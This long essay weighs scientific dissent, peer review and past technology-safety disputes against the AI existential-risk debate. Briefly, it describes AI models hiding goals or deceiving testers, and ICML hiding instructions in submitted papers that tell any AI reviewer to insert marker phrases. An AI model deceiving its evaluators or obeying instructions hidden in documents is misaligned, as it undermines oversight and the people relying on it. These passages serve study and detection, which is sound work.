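Longino's norm of uptake applies to dissenters too, which gives a reason to stop answering someone who repeats a claim for years without dealing with the replies, since that person is no longer taking part in the discussion. The norm is hard to apply because, as Miller notes, dissenters usually do offer arguments, and outsiders struggle to tell a relevant response from a repetitive one. Intemann and de Melo-Martín (2014), in *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?*, describe a separate concern that dissent about climate change and evolution has forced scientists to devote resources to responding.

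An unpopular idea can be worth funding even if nobody believes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher drew attention in the 1990s to how diversity within scientific communities can help them find the truth. For example, suppose 40 researchers want to solve a problem, and all of them think approach A has a 90% chance of being the right one and approach B a 10% chance. If an approach is right, each person working on it has an independent 10% chance of finding the solution.

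If all 40 researchers work on approach A, the community has an 89% chance of success. The last few add almost nothing to that chance, because someone else will probably have found the solution already. If ten of them switch to approach B, the chance rises to 93%. So the community does best when a quarter of its researchers work on an idea that everybody, including those ten, expects to fail.

This example includes only the chance of finding an answer. If the unlikely idea is that a product will kill people, the potential harm strengthens the case for paying someone to test the idea.

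### When dissent does harm

Scientists have to accept or reject claims without being certain, so they always risk being wrong. Philosophers call this inductive risk. How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the example that people should be much surer that a drug has no serious side effects than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

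Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, use inductive risk to separate useful dissent from dissent that holds science back. They first consider judging dissenters by their motives. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, once offered scientists $10,000 for results contradicting a report by the UN's climate panel, which looks like an attempt to buy a conclusion. But scientists often set out to get a particular result, and a desire for money or fame can lead them to useful work that others have neglected. Motives are also hard to prove, and some climate sceptics may sincerely believe what they say.

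Biddle and Leuschner conclude that dissent from a hypothesis holds science back if all of the following are true:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research breaks established scientific standards.
3. It avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
4. The risks to producers and the risks to the public fall largely on different people.

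Research on bisphenol A, an industrial chemical, gives an example of a broken standard. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses found a link with harmful effects, but none of the industry-funded studies did. Expert guidance in toxicology is to choose animals that respond to the kind of substance being tested. Bisphenol A is toxic because it resembles oestrogen, but some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen.

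Such dissent can slow research as well as policy. In 2005, after a newspaper publicised two critics' attack on the climatologist Michael Mann's temperature graph, a congressman demanded Mann's funding sources, computer code and research history. Mann had to get legal advice before responding. Biddle and Leuschner contrast this with bad research disputing Einstein's account of simultaneity, which would hardly affect physics because no powerful group would gain by promoting it.

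The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann objected to these criteria in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018). People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who question the safety of childhood vaccines, do obvious harm, but their dissent hurts drug companies, so it doesn't fit a test about favouring producers. De Melo-Martín and Intemann also argue that the two sides often disagree about whether anyone has broken a standard, because one side sees a signal where the other sees noise.

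Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021), replies that the AIDS and vaccine cases don't strictly refute Biddle and Leuschner, who offered sufficient conditions, not necessary ones. But a test that misses such clear cases isn't much use. Miller therefore proposes that dissent is inappropriate if it fails any of three requirements. It must come from a politically legitimate process, which rules out massive lobbying, for instance. The harm from a mistake must fall fairly across society. The dissenters must use standards of evidence that don't make a particular result nearly impossible to reach.

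Miller's example of an unworkable standard is an industry study of genetically modified corn. In one experiment, almost all the ladybirds that ate the corn had died after eight days. In the next, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe.

Miller's fairness requirement is hard to apply when the two sides disagree about what the risks are. AIDS denialists said that the drugs caused the symptoms, so they thought treatment put patients at unfair risk. Miller would go by whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge, using the three conditions from 2013. That works for AIDS, where there is a strong medical consensus, but it means that the fairness test can depend on already having a consensus.

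Another paper, *On epistemically detrimental dissent*, drops hidden agendas and severe consequences from the definition. It argues that the definition should depend on whether someone produces skewed science and spreads it effectively to the public.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann doubt that anyone should target dissent at all. *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014) calls the practice "both misguided and dangerous". Miller partly agrees, and thinks it may be better to deal with the causes of bad dissent, although that isn't always practical.

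### Two minorities on AI risk

Yudkowsky's near-certainty that superhuman AI would kill everyone is plainly a minority view. The opposite view, that the risk is negligible, is less clearly one. Nobody has shown close to 95% agreement on whether AI will cause a catastrophe or how likely one is, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that extinction probabilities are reliable enough to guide policy. If there is a majority view, it is probably that the risk of catastrophe is neither negligible nor close to certain. That view covers probabilities from perhaps 1% to 90%, and people who hold it can want entirely different policies.

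Even a clearer majority would have trouble meeting Miller's condition of shared standards. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found no shared definition of AI. Some compared machines with people, as Alan Turing's imitation game does, while others defined dangerous AI by consciousness or sentience, which nobody knows how to measure.

Biddle and Leuschner's criteria can still be tried on both groups, taking the modest middle view as the hypothesis they reject.

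| Criterion | "Catastrophe is near certain" | "The risk is negligible" |
|---|---|---|
| Severe consequences if the dissenters are wrong but get their way | Yes, in lost medicine and wealth, though people could start building again | Yes, possibly extinction |
| Breaks established standards | Hard to say, as the field has few standards for such forecasts | Hard to say, and much of the case is opinion, not research |
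| Favours producers over the public | No, it would shut the producers down | Often, though LeCun's main worry is concentrated power |
| Risks fall on different people | Partly, since companies would lose money but patients would lose treatments | Partly, since extinction would kill the producers too |

Neither group meets all four criteria. The near-certain group could never meet them all while it wanted to close the industry, however badly it argued. This illustrates de Melo-Martín and Intemann's objection that a test designed to identify dissent that helps an industry will miss dissent that hurts one. A sceptic could reasonably complain that the test is biased.

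Miller's fairness requirement doesn't settle the matter either. People concerned about AI risk say that building advanced AI imposes an unfair risk on everyone alive. Sceptics say that stopping it would deny people cures and leave control of the technology with a few companies or governments. Miller would favour the view more likely to rest on knowledge, but the two sides disagree about which view that is.

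The requirement of workable evidence is more useful, because it can identify bad arguments in both camps. If a concerned person argues that good behaviour in tests is never reassuring because a dangerous system would hide its goals, no test result could lower that person's estimate of the risk. A sceptic makes the opposite mistake by refusing to take the risk seriously until an AI system has caused a catastrophe. Both can repair their position by naming in advance a result that would change their mind. If they refuse, other researchers have a decent reason to stop answering them, even though the refusal doesn't show that they are wrong.

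The same goes for individual experiments. A company that tested its model for deception only with questions that gave it no reason to deceive would be doing something like testing a chemical on a strain of rat that is insensitive to it. A critic would be doing much the same by trying hundreds of scripted scenarios that tempt the model to deceive and reporting only the few in which it did.

There is a good case for funding research by both minorities. If catastrophe is even 10% likely, research on controlling AI is valuable, whether or not the people doing it think catastrophe is probable. Sceptics are well placed to design tests that could show the danger is small. Since reassuring evidence narrows the gap between the camps much faster than alarming evidence does, a few such tests might do more for agreement than another round of warnings. The case for funding their research does not give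 either group a claim to decide policy.

### Financial interests

A financial interest makes a person's claims weaker evidence when those claims serve the interest. Suppose a company scientist would call the firm's product safe 99% of the time if it were safe, and 90% of the time if it were dangerous. The statement "it's safe" then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. The statement "it's dangerous" has a ratio of 10, because the scientist would say so 10% of the time if the product were dangerous and only 1% if it were safe. The claim of safety may still be true, and other people can check the scientist's data.

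AI companies have an obvious reason to play down the danger. Seth Baum (2018), in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, considered whether they might promote doubt to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies had. Baum judged that most of the scepticism at the time was honest intellectual debate. But he thought companies could easily exploit it, since the subject is so uncertain and there were already plenty of sincere sceptics to promote. Nick Clegg, for example, was Meta's president of global affairs when he argued that AI's current problems deserved full attention. His job is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't count against sceptics with no stake in a company.

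The opposite charge is that talk of extinction serves the companies. It makes their products sound immensely powerful, which may attract investors, and it can support rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Bareis and colleagues suspect that several prominent Silicon Valley figures make alarming claims about AI out of strategic opportunism. Safety organisations have interests too, since many depend on donors who already think the risk is high.

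In the tobacco dispute, everyone knew which answer the companies wanted. An AI executive might gain from either answer, so an executive's warning isn't clearly a confession against interest, as the company scientist's was above. Hinton's warnings are a better example because, according to Swoboda and colleagues, he left Google mainly so that he could criticise it freely. His departure is stronger evidence that he is sincere than that he is right.

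According to Miller, people may discount dissent when knowledge best explains the majority view and money or personal investment best explains the minority one. In the AI risk debate, people can offer an unflattering explanation for either camp's view, and there is no settled majority to use for comparison.

### The distraction argument

A related complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Swoboda and colleagues set this out as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects distract people from present harms.

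Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for the first premise. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that than fear of extinction. Executives have dominated policy debates in many industries, usually by playing risks down. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk. Web searches and funding for AI ethics held steady or grew while concern about extinction was rising.

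They also deny that attention to one risk must take attention away from another. Rules that make companies test their systems could help with both. But they concede that some trade-offs are real. For instance, someone worried about present harms might prioritize removing biased and toxic material from training data, which might do little about existential risk.

One of these philosophers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. That interest is a reason for readers to recheck the evidence, which is reasonable but limited. A veto in one state and some search trends can't show what journalists, officials and researchers would have worked on otherwise.

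Bareis and colleagues, by contrast, describe the existential risk literature as full of bold claims with little support, and say that its speculation is bad for the regulation of present harms. Their method was careful. They narrowed 233 search results from two academic databases to 81 papers, and at least two of them read each one. But their research questions were about how the papers define AI, how they treat time and probability, and what social conditions they assume. None was about where money or attention had gone, so the review supports the criticism of the papers much better than it supports the claim that they distract from present harms.

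The two studies are compatible on the main point, because many papers on extinction could be poorly argued without having taken anything away from work on bias or privacy.

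## What peer review filters and how scientific disputes end

All 81 papers that Bareis and colleagues criticised for bold claims with little support had passed peer review. How reliably referees judge papers therefore matters to anyone who hopes academic debate will settle the dispute over AI risk. Journals and conferences have tested their own referees by giving the same paper to two groups or by planting mistakes for them to find.

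### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS is one of the main conferences in machine learning, a field where a conference paper counts for as much as a journal article. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with five times as many papers and kept it secret from the reviewers. The two experiments had almost the same results, which are reported in Cortes and Lawrence (2021), *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

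| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Neither accepted, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions if both committees had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

About half of each year's programme depended on which reviewers a paper happened to get. The committees still agreed more often than chance would predict. In 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper the first had rejected.

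Many of the splits were over borderline papers. The 2021 organisers showed the senior reviewers what the other committee had written and asked what they now thought. In 48% of answers they called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did they say the other committee had been right. The people who replied may have been unusually diligent, so their confidence may have been partly deserved. But hardly any changed their minds, even though they were specialists reading equally qualified colleagues' assessments of a short technical paper.

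Some splits were more serious, because one committee had found a wrong proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. The chairs rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, after deciding each had a fatal flaw.

To explain the disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence also modeled each score as the sum of a quality that all reviewers see, the reviewer's general generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they removed generosity, personal opinion accounted for half of the remaining variation. Seven years later, they found no correlation between the scores of the 414 accepted papers and their citation counts. Among the rejected papers they could trace, those with higher scores did get more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had identified weak papers well but strong ones poorly.

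Citations measure a paper's influence, which isn't the same as whether it is right. Agreement between reviewing committees doesn't show that a paper is right either. As the researchers point out, two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by the length of the reference list.

### Planted errors

The NeurIPS experiments can't show what share of mistakes reviewers catch, since nobody knew how many mistakes the papers contained. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) avoided this problem in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* by adding known errors to papers. They enrolled 607 reviewers from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and sent them three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

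Some reviewers had training between the papers, either face to face or from a self-taught package, but it made little difference. Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies and found that training may slightly improve the detection of errors. The *BMJ* reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments by chance. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. An earlier trial at the same journal had similar results. Its 221 reviewers mentioned two of the planted weaknesses on average, and hiding the authors' names from them didn't help.

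Journals normally use more than one referee. If each independently finds 29% of the major errors, as in the first *BMJ* paper, three referees together will find about 64% and miss about three of the nine. Real referees probably find fewer, because they tend to notice the same conspicuous errors.

The same figures give a rough likelihood ratio for approval. Suppose a paper has an even chance of containing one fatal mistake, each of three referees has a 29% chance of catching it, and the editor rejects the paper if any of them does. Approval then raises the probability that the paper is free of the mistake from 50% to 74%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. This is much stronger evidence than the 1.1 for the company scientist who nearly always says the product is safe, but a single good objection from a critic could still outweigh it.

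Machine-learning reviewers may be no better than medical ones at finding flaws. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test at a major conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. Still, a single careful referee can find a flaw that undermines a whole paper. According to a *Retraction Note* (2026) on a report in theoretical computer science, an anonymous referee found a gap in the proof of a lemma on which every result in the report depended.

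Passing peer review shows that a few qualified people read a paper and found nothing they thought disqualifying. Referees of a paper on AI risk can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, whether the statistics are sound and whether the author has described other people's work fairly, but not whether AI systems will seek power in 2070. Joseph Carlsmith's long version of the argument for existential risk was reviewed unusually openly, with invited readers publishing their comments and their own probabilities. Their estimates of the risk ranged from below 0.001% to above 77%, though they had all read the same argument, broken down into the same premises.

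### Where people publish arguments about AI risk

Journals have published some of the philosophical work on AI risk, such as the papers in Bareis and colleagues' review. Much of the rest appears in places that don't require peer review. AI companies release reports on the safety of their own models. Writers on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum can get detailed criticism within hours, mostly from readers who already take the subject seriously. Sceptics have relied more on newspapers, interviews and social media.

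Researchers post most technical work first on arXiv, a free online repository, often months before a journal or conference accepts it. Its moderators check that a submission is a scholarly article and is filed under the right subject, but they don't peer-review it. One of them wrote in *moderating principles* (2022), "There is essentially no quality control."

In October 2025 arXiv tightened its practice in computer science for review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view. Moderators had previously accepted both at their discretion. *Attention Authors* (2025) says a journal or conference must now have peer-reviewed and accepted such a paper before arXiv will consider it. A passage quoted in HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* attributes the change to AI, which had made papers fast and easy to write, especially those without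 new results. 404 Media had to correct a story that wrongly suggested the change was a ban on all computer science papers still under review.

But the two affected kinds of paper matter a lot for AI risk. A team that catches a model deceiving its testers can still post the experiment immediately. But anyone who wants to post a paper in arXiv's computer science section arguing that such experiments do, or don't, point to catastrophe must first get it accepted by a journal or conference. One option is ICML, another large machine-learning conference, whose position-paper track received 743 submissions in 2026. The rule probably raises the average quality of papers on arXiv, but it probably also moves more of the argument to forums and newsletters, where people mostly read those they already agree with.

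arXiv followed this in 2026 with a penalty. According to CERN Courier (2026), authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, now risk a year's suspension. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* mentions a study that found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted on preprint servers in 2025 alone.

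Reviewers have been using AI too. The detection company Pangram ran its software on all the reviews for ICLR 2026, a third big machine-learning conference, and classified 21% of them, or 15,899, as entirely AI-generated. Pangram sells this software, so it benefits if the problem looks large. But it also ran the software on reviews from 2022, before AI writing tools were common, and classified none of the human-written ones as entirely AI-generated. The ICLR organisers responded that reviewers who posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected.

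Reviewers under one of the ICML conference's two policies had agreed not to use AI at all, and the organisers tested whether they complied. To each submitted paper, the organisers added an instruction, invisible to human readers, telling any AI system to include in its review two phrases picked at random from a list of 170,000. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report that searching for these phrases identified 506 reviewers who had broken the ban in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews. ICML requires some authors to review other people's submissions, and Agarwal and colleagues explain in another version of the post that 398 of the 506 were reviewing under this requirement. The organisers rejected the 497 papers linked to those 398 reviewers. This method would mostly catch people who gave an AI system the whole paper and copied its answer, so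 1% is a minimum. When Kim and colleagues surveyed participants anonymously afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used AI.

Kim and colleagues also ran a randomised trial at the same conference. They assigned some papers and reviewers to the ban and others to a policy that let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper. Acceptance rates under the two policies differed by at most half a percentage point. This is weak evidence that AI reviewing is harmless, because the trial compared policies rather than actual AI use, and many people in both groups broke the policy they were assigned.

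AI reviewers may be better than people at finding mistakes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through eleven AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Litvak didn't test human reviewers on the same papers or check how many of the systems' other complaints were wrong. The best system made 512 comments in all, so an editor would have had many to sort through.

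Litvak found that running the same model several times turned up no extra errors, while pooling all the systems raised the total to 93. So if three referees consult the same chatbot, their approval is worth little more than one referee's, and the calculation that took a paper from 50% to 74% no longer applies. The seven errors that every system missed were all things Litvak had deleted from the papers. Omissions are also a typical weakness of arguments about AI risk. Dung, for instance, objected to adding up the ways humanity might survive because the list may leave some out.

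### Reading agreement from citations

Referees judge one paper at a time, and a person would have to read thousands to learn whether a whole field has settled a question. In *The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman estimate this from citations, without reading the papers. They reason that scientists in rival camps mostly cite their own side, and that once a dispute is over, everyone cites the same work.

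1. They search a database for papers on the question, such as whether smoking causes cancer, and record which of these papers cite each other.
2. For each period, a program sorts the papers into groups so that citations stay inside the groups as far as possible.
3. They subtract the share of citations that would stay inside the groups by chance. Network researchers call the difference modularity.
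4. They allow for the size of the network, since large networks tend to score higher, and follow the score over time.

Suppose a literature has two equal camps and 90% of citations stay within a camp. If citations were random, half would stay within a camp, so the modularity is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the share later drops to 55%, the modularity falls to 0.05 and the camps have almost disappeared.

Shwed and Bearman tested this method on questions with known answers. In the research on smoking and cancer and the research on coffee and cancer, internal divisions became less important as scientists came to agree that smoking causes cancer and coffee doesn't. So the method can detect agreement that a product is harmful and agreement that it isn't. They also found that debates follow different paths. Some spiral, as scientists answer one question and then argue about a harder one. Others cycle, with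 the same question reopening repeatedly, and some never involved much scientific dispute.

The score is attractive for policy because a few dissenters can't change it much, however many newspapers quote them. But a citation may be an attack, as Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark pointed out in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012). Two camps that constantly argue will also cite each other often, and a program that only counts links could classify this as agreement.

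The method could fail on AI risk for a more basic reason. Sceptics have made their case largely outside academic journals, so a citation database would contain mainly concerned authors citing each other. The score might well be low because most of the opposition was missing from the data, and readers could mistake this for a consensus that the risk is serious.

### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active in research, then compared these scientists' small fields with similar fields whose eminent scientist had not died.

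After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published much less in the field. Scientists who had never worked with the star published over 8% more. Most of these scientists were new to the field, and few were established rivals. They drew on different earlier research, and a disproportionate share of their papers became highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a field's leader while the leader was alive.

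This supports part of Planck's remark, because the death of a prominent scientist changes what a field works on and who works on it. But Azoulay and colleagues measured publications and citations, so they can't tell whether the newcomers were right and the star wrong. A field could lose a true theory this way if its best defender died early.

Waiting for a new generation of scientists would not help much with AI risk, because a scientific career lasts about 40 years and Hinton's 10% estimate was for the next decade. The study gives a reason to be careful about treating the views of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun as the views of the whole field, because younger researchers may be keeping quiet about their disagreements with all three.

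### One minority that won and one that lost

Two Australians revived the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers, which researchers had dropped by the 1950s. In 1979 the pathologist Robin Warren noticed curved bacteria in samples of stomach tissue, and in 1982 he and a younger doctor, Barry Marshall, grew them in culture. Two years later Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, and developed an inflamed stomach. This experiment is the most famous part of the story, but it was weak evidence about ulcers because it involved only one person and he didn't develop an ulcer.

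Trials on patients ended the dispute. In one, which Hentschel and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993, 104 people with duodenal ulcers took a drug to reduce stomach acid, along with either antibiotics or a placebo. Over the following year, ulcers came back in 8% of those who took antibiotics and 86% of those who took the placebo. In 1994 an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection, and in 2005 Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize.

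The chemists who claimed to have achieved cold fusion were equally qualified, and their claim would have mattered even more if true. On 23 March 1989, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. They had passed a current through heavy water using a palladium electrode, and reported more heat than any chemical reaction could explain.

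Other laboratories could try the experiment within days, and many did. Ordinary fusion on that scale would also have given off enough neutrons to kill anyone nearby, but Pons and Fleischmann were unharmed. Teams at Caltech, MIT and the British laboratory at Harwell found neither the heat nor the radiation. By November a panel for the US Department of Energy had found no convincing evidence for the claim. A second review for the department in 2004 reached much the same conclusion. Google later funded about 30 researchers to look again, and they reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they had found no sign of the effect.

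A small, persistent minority of scientists works on cold fusion and holds conferences about it. Other physicists moved on without persuading them, which was reasonable because they had tried to reproduce the claimed effect and kept failing, even with better equipment.

In the first few months, an outsider would have struggled to tell these two minorities apart, because each had a striking result and many doubters in its field. People with unpopular views about AI, at either extreme, like to compare themselves to Marshall, but the comparison only works in hindsight. A test that opponents could run themselves, with an outcome they could count, separated the two cases.

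Continental drift is closer to the AI dispute, because nobody could rerun the opening of the Atlantic. The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener, who died in 1930, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined. Most geologists rejected the idea for decades, partly because he couldn't explain what would move the continents. The Earth's magnetic field reverses direction from time to time, and in 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews worked out that this should have left visible evidence. If new sea floor forms at a mid-ocean ridge and spreads outwards, the rock on both sides should carry matching stripes of normal and reversed magnetism. Surveys published in 1966 showed strikingly symmetrical stripes, and within a few years most geologists had changed their minds.

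### A dispute that a computer could check

Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists can sometimes end a dispute without having to persuade anyone. A recent example involves 3-SAT, a logic puzzle made up of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Each condition involves three true-or-false variables, and the task is to find out whether any combination of values satisfies every condition. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts for n variables, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

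There are faster methods, but all those people knew of still took time that grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed what became known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ greater than zero. For 27 years nobody could prove or refute it. Many researchers believed it and showed that a long list of other problems must be hard if it is true.

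Peer review was not a reliable guide here either. In 2025 a computer science journal published an article claiming to prove that SAT, the general form of the puzzle, needs exponential time. Allender and Williams (2025) replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the argument fell far short of a proof because it made an unwarranted assumption about all possible ways of solving the puzzle. Readers who couldn't follow the mathematics had to choose between the journal's referees and two well-known specialists.

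*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes how an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. The model found a method for 3-SAT whose running time grows more slowly than 2^(δn) for every positive δ. The result came with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

The checking uses a language called Lean. The author writes out every step of the proof in a form that leaves nothing to the reader's judgement, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps, rejecting the proof if any step fails. People still have to check that the Lean statement is the one they care about. For a result like this, that means reading some definitions, which is far easier than following the whole argument. OpenAI had an obvious commercial interest in announcing a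 famous result, but that didn't matter because anyone could run the check. The simpler proofs then helped people understand why the result is true.

A proof checker such as Lean can't settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because it checks only whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and the two camps disagree about the premises. The two-premise argument from *AI Survival Stories* would be easy to write in Lean, and the program would accept it. It would also accept a sceptic's version in which powerful systems turn out to be harmless.

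Those premises would also be hard to state precisely enough. "3-SAT" and "number of steps" have exact definitions that every computer scientist accepts, while the literature on existential risk has no shared definition of AI. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification, but nobody knows how to write a specification for "does not seek power" or "leaves humanity in control".

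A proof about 3-SAT also covers more than evidence from AI systems can, because it holds for every puzzle of that kind, including ones that nobody will ever write down. Good behaviour in ten thousand AI systems doesn't prove that the next one will behave well, especially if it is much more capable. Medicine has the same problem, but doctors can treat more patients and count the results, while nobody can repeat a civilisation's history to see how often AI harms it.

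That leaves the approach that worked for continental drift. Vine and Matthews couldn't watch an ocean open, so they worked out what the sea floor should look like now if one had. Concerned and sceptical researchers would similarly have to find a result in present-day AI systems that one theory predicts and the other rules out. Nearly everyone expects next year's models to be more capable than this year's, so an increase in capability won't show which theory is right.

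## Past disputes over the safety of new technologies

When scientists disagree about whether a new technology is safe, somebody has to decide whether to go ahead in the meantime. Geologists could wait half a century for the evidence on continental drift because nothing dangerous depended on the answer. Since the 1970s, scientists have had at least five disputes over new technologies in which the feared harm could have reached a great many people, or everyone. Two such disputes are still going on.

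### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another and to copy the result by growing it in bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some biologists feared that a bacterium carrying genes for cancer or antibiotic resistance would escape from a laboratory and spread.

In July 1974 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had planned such an experiment himself, published an open letter with several colleagues. They asked researchers to pause two kinds of work, which Time's *Doomsday* describes as experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested. Everyone still observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary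 moratorium in the history of science.

About 150 scientists and some lawyers met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how research on recombinant DNA could restart. In *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian Luis Campos calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human" and says that the participants started writing guidelines only after the lawyers mentioned liability, though people now tend to remember it as a model of scientists governing themselves. The National Institutes of Health issued rules in June 1976 that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. For some of these, the host had to be a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

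The rules let the work continue, so researchers could test how dangerous it was. Volunteers swallowed K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it disappeared from their guts within days. In 1979 Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at the NIH reported a more direct test. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 and then fed the bacteria to mice or injected them. A tiny dose of the virus can infect a mouse, but the bacteria carrying its DNA almost never caused an infection.

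The NIH relaxed its rules in stages, then rapidly in the early 1980s, about eight years after the letter. Other industrial countries did much the same. This caution probably delayed the research by two or three years at most.

The remaining critics never got proof that every combination of genes was safe, and a test of one mouse virus in one weak strain of bacteria couldn't have provided it. They lost most of their audience as laboratories did thousands of experiments without an outbreak. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the alarm had been a mistake. Some of the critics began to oppose releasing engineered organisms into fields, which restarted the argument over safety.

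### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a ring near Geneva in which physicists smash protons together at close to the speed of light. Before it opened in 2008, critics feared that a collision could create a microscopic black hole that would grow until it swallowed the Earth. People had raised a similar alarm in 1999 about an older American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). They feared it could create strangelets, hypothetical specks of matter that might convert everything they touched into more strangelets. Nearly all particle physicists thought both dangers were negligible. A handful of scientists and members of the public disagreed, and a few of them went to court.

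The physicists' main argument was that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars at energies higher than any collider can reach, and have not destroyed them. But this argument is incomplete, because anything a cosmic ray creates keeps much of the ray's speed and may fly straight through the planet, while two beams meeting head-on can create something slow enough to stay.

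Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano set out to close the gap in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe their case as three arguments in sequence, each of which is needed only if the previous one fails:

1. Several different physical theories imply that such a tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once.
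2. If it didn't evaporate, it would probably keep its electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, so the collider's would be nothing new.
3. If black holes turned out to be both stable and neutral, one possibility is that they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet is going to last anyway. Otherwise they would grow quickly, in which case those made by cosmic rays would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars. These are dead stars dense enough to stop even a fast black hole, and astronomers can see plenty of old ones.

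The Large Hadron Collider started up in September 2008. An American court dismissed a suit against it that month and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, but neither ruled on the physics. A sound argument ended the dispute for most physicists, while for everyone else it ended when CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, turned the machine on. This was about ten years after the first alarm over RHIC, an earlier collider. A few critics kept objecting, but fewer people paid attention.

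### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues didn't claim to have found a mistake in the physics. Their point was that a safety report can only give the probability of disaster if its own argument is sound, while the public needs to know the probability of disaster, including the possibility that the experts have slipped up. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

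P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

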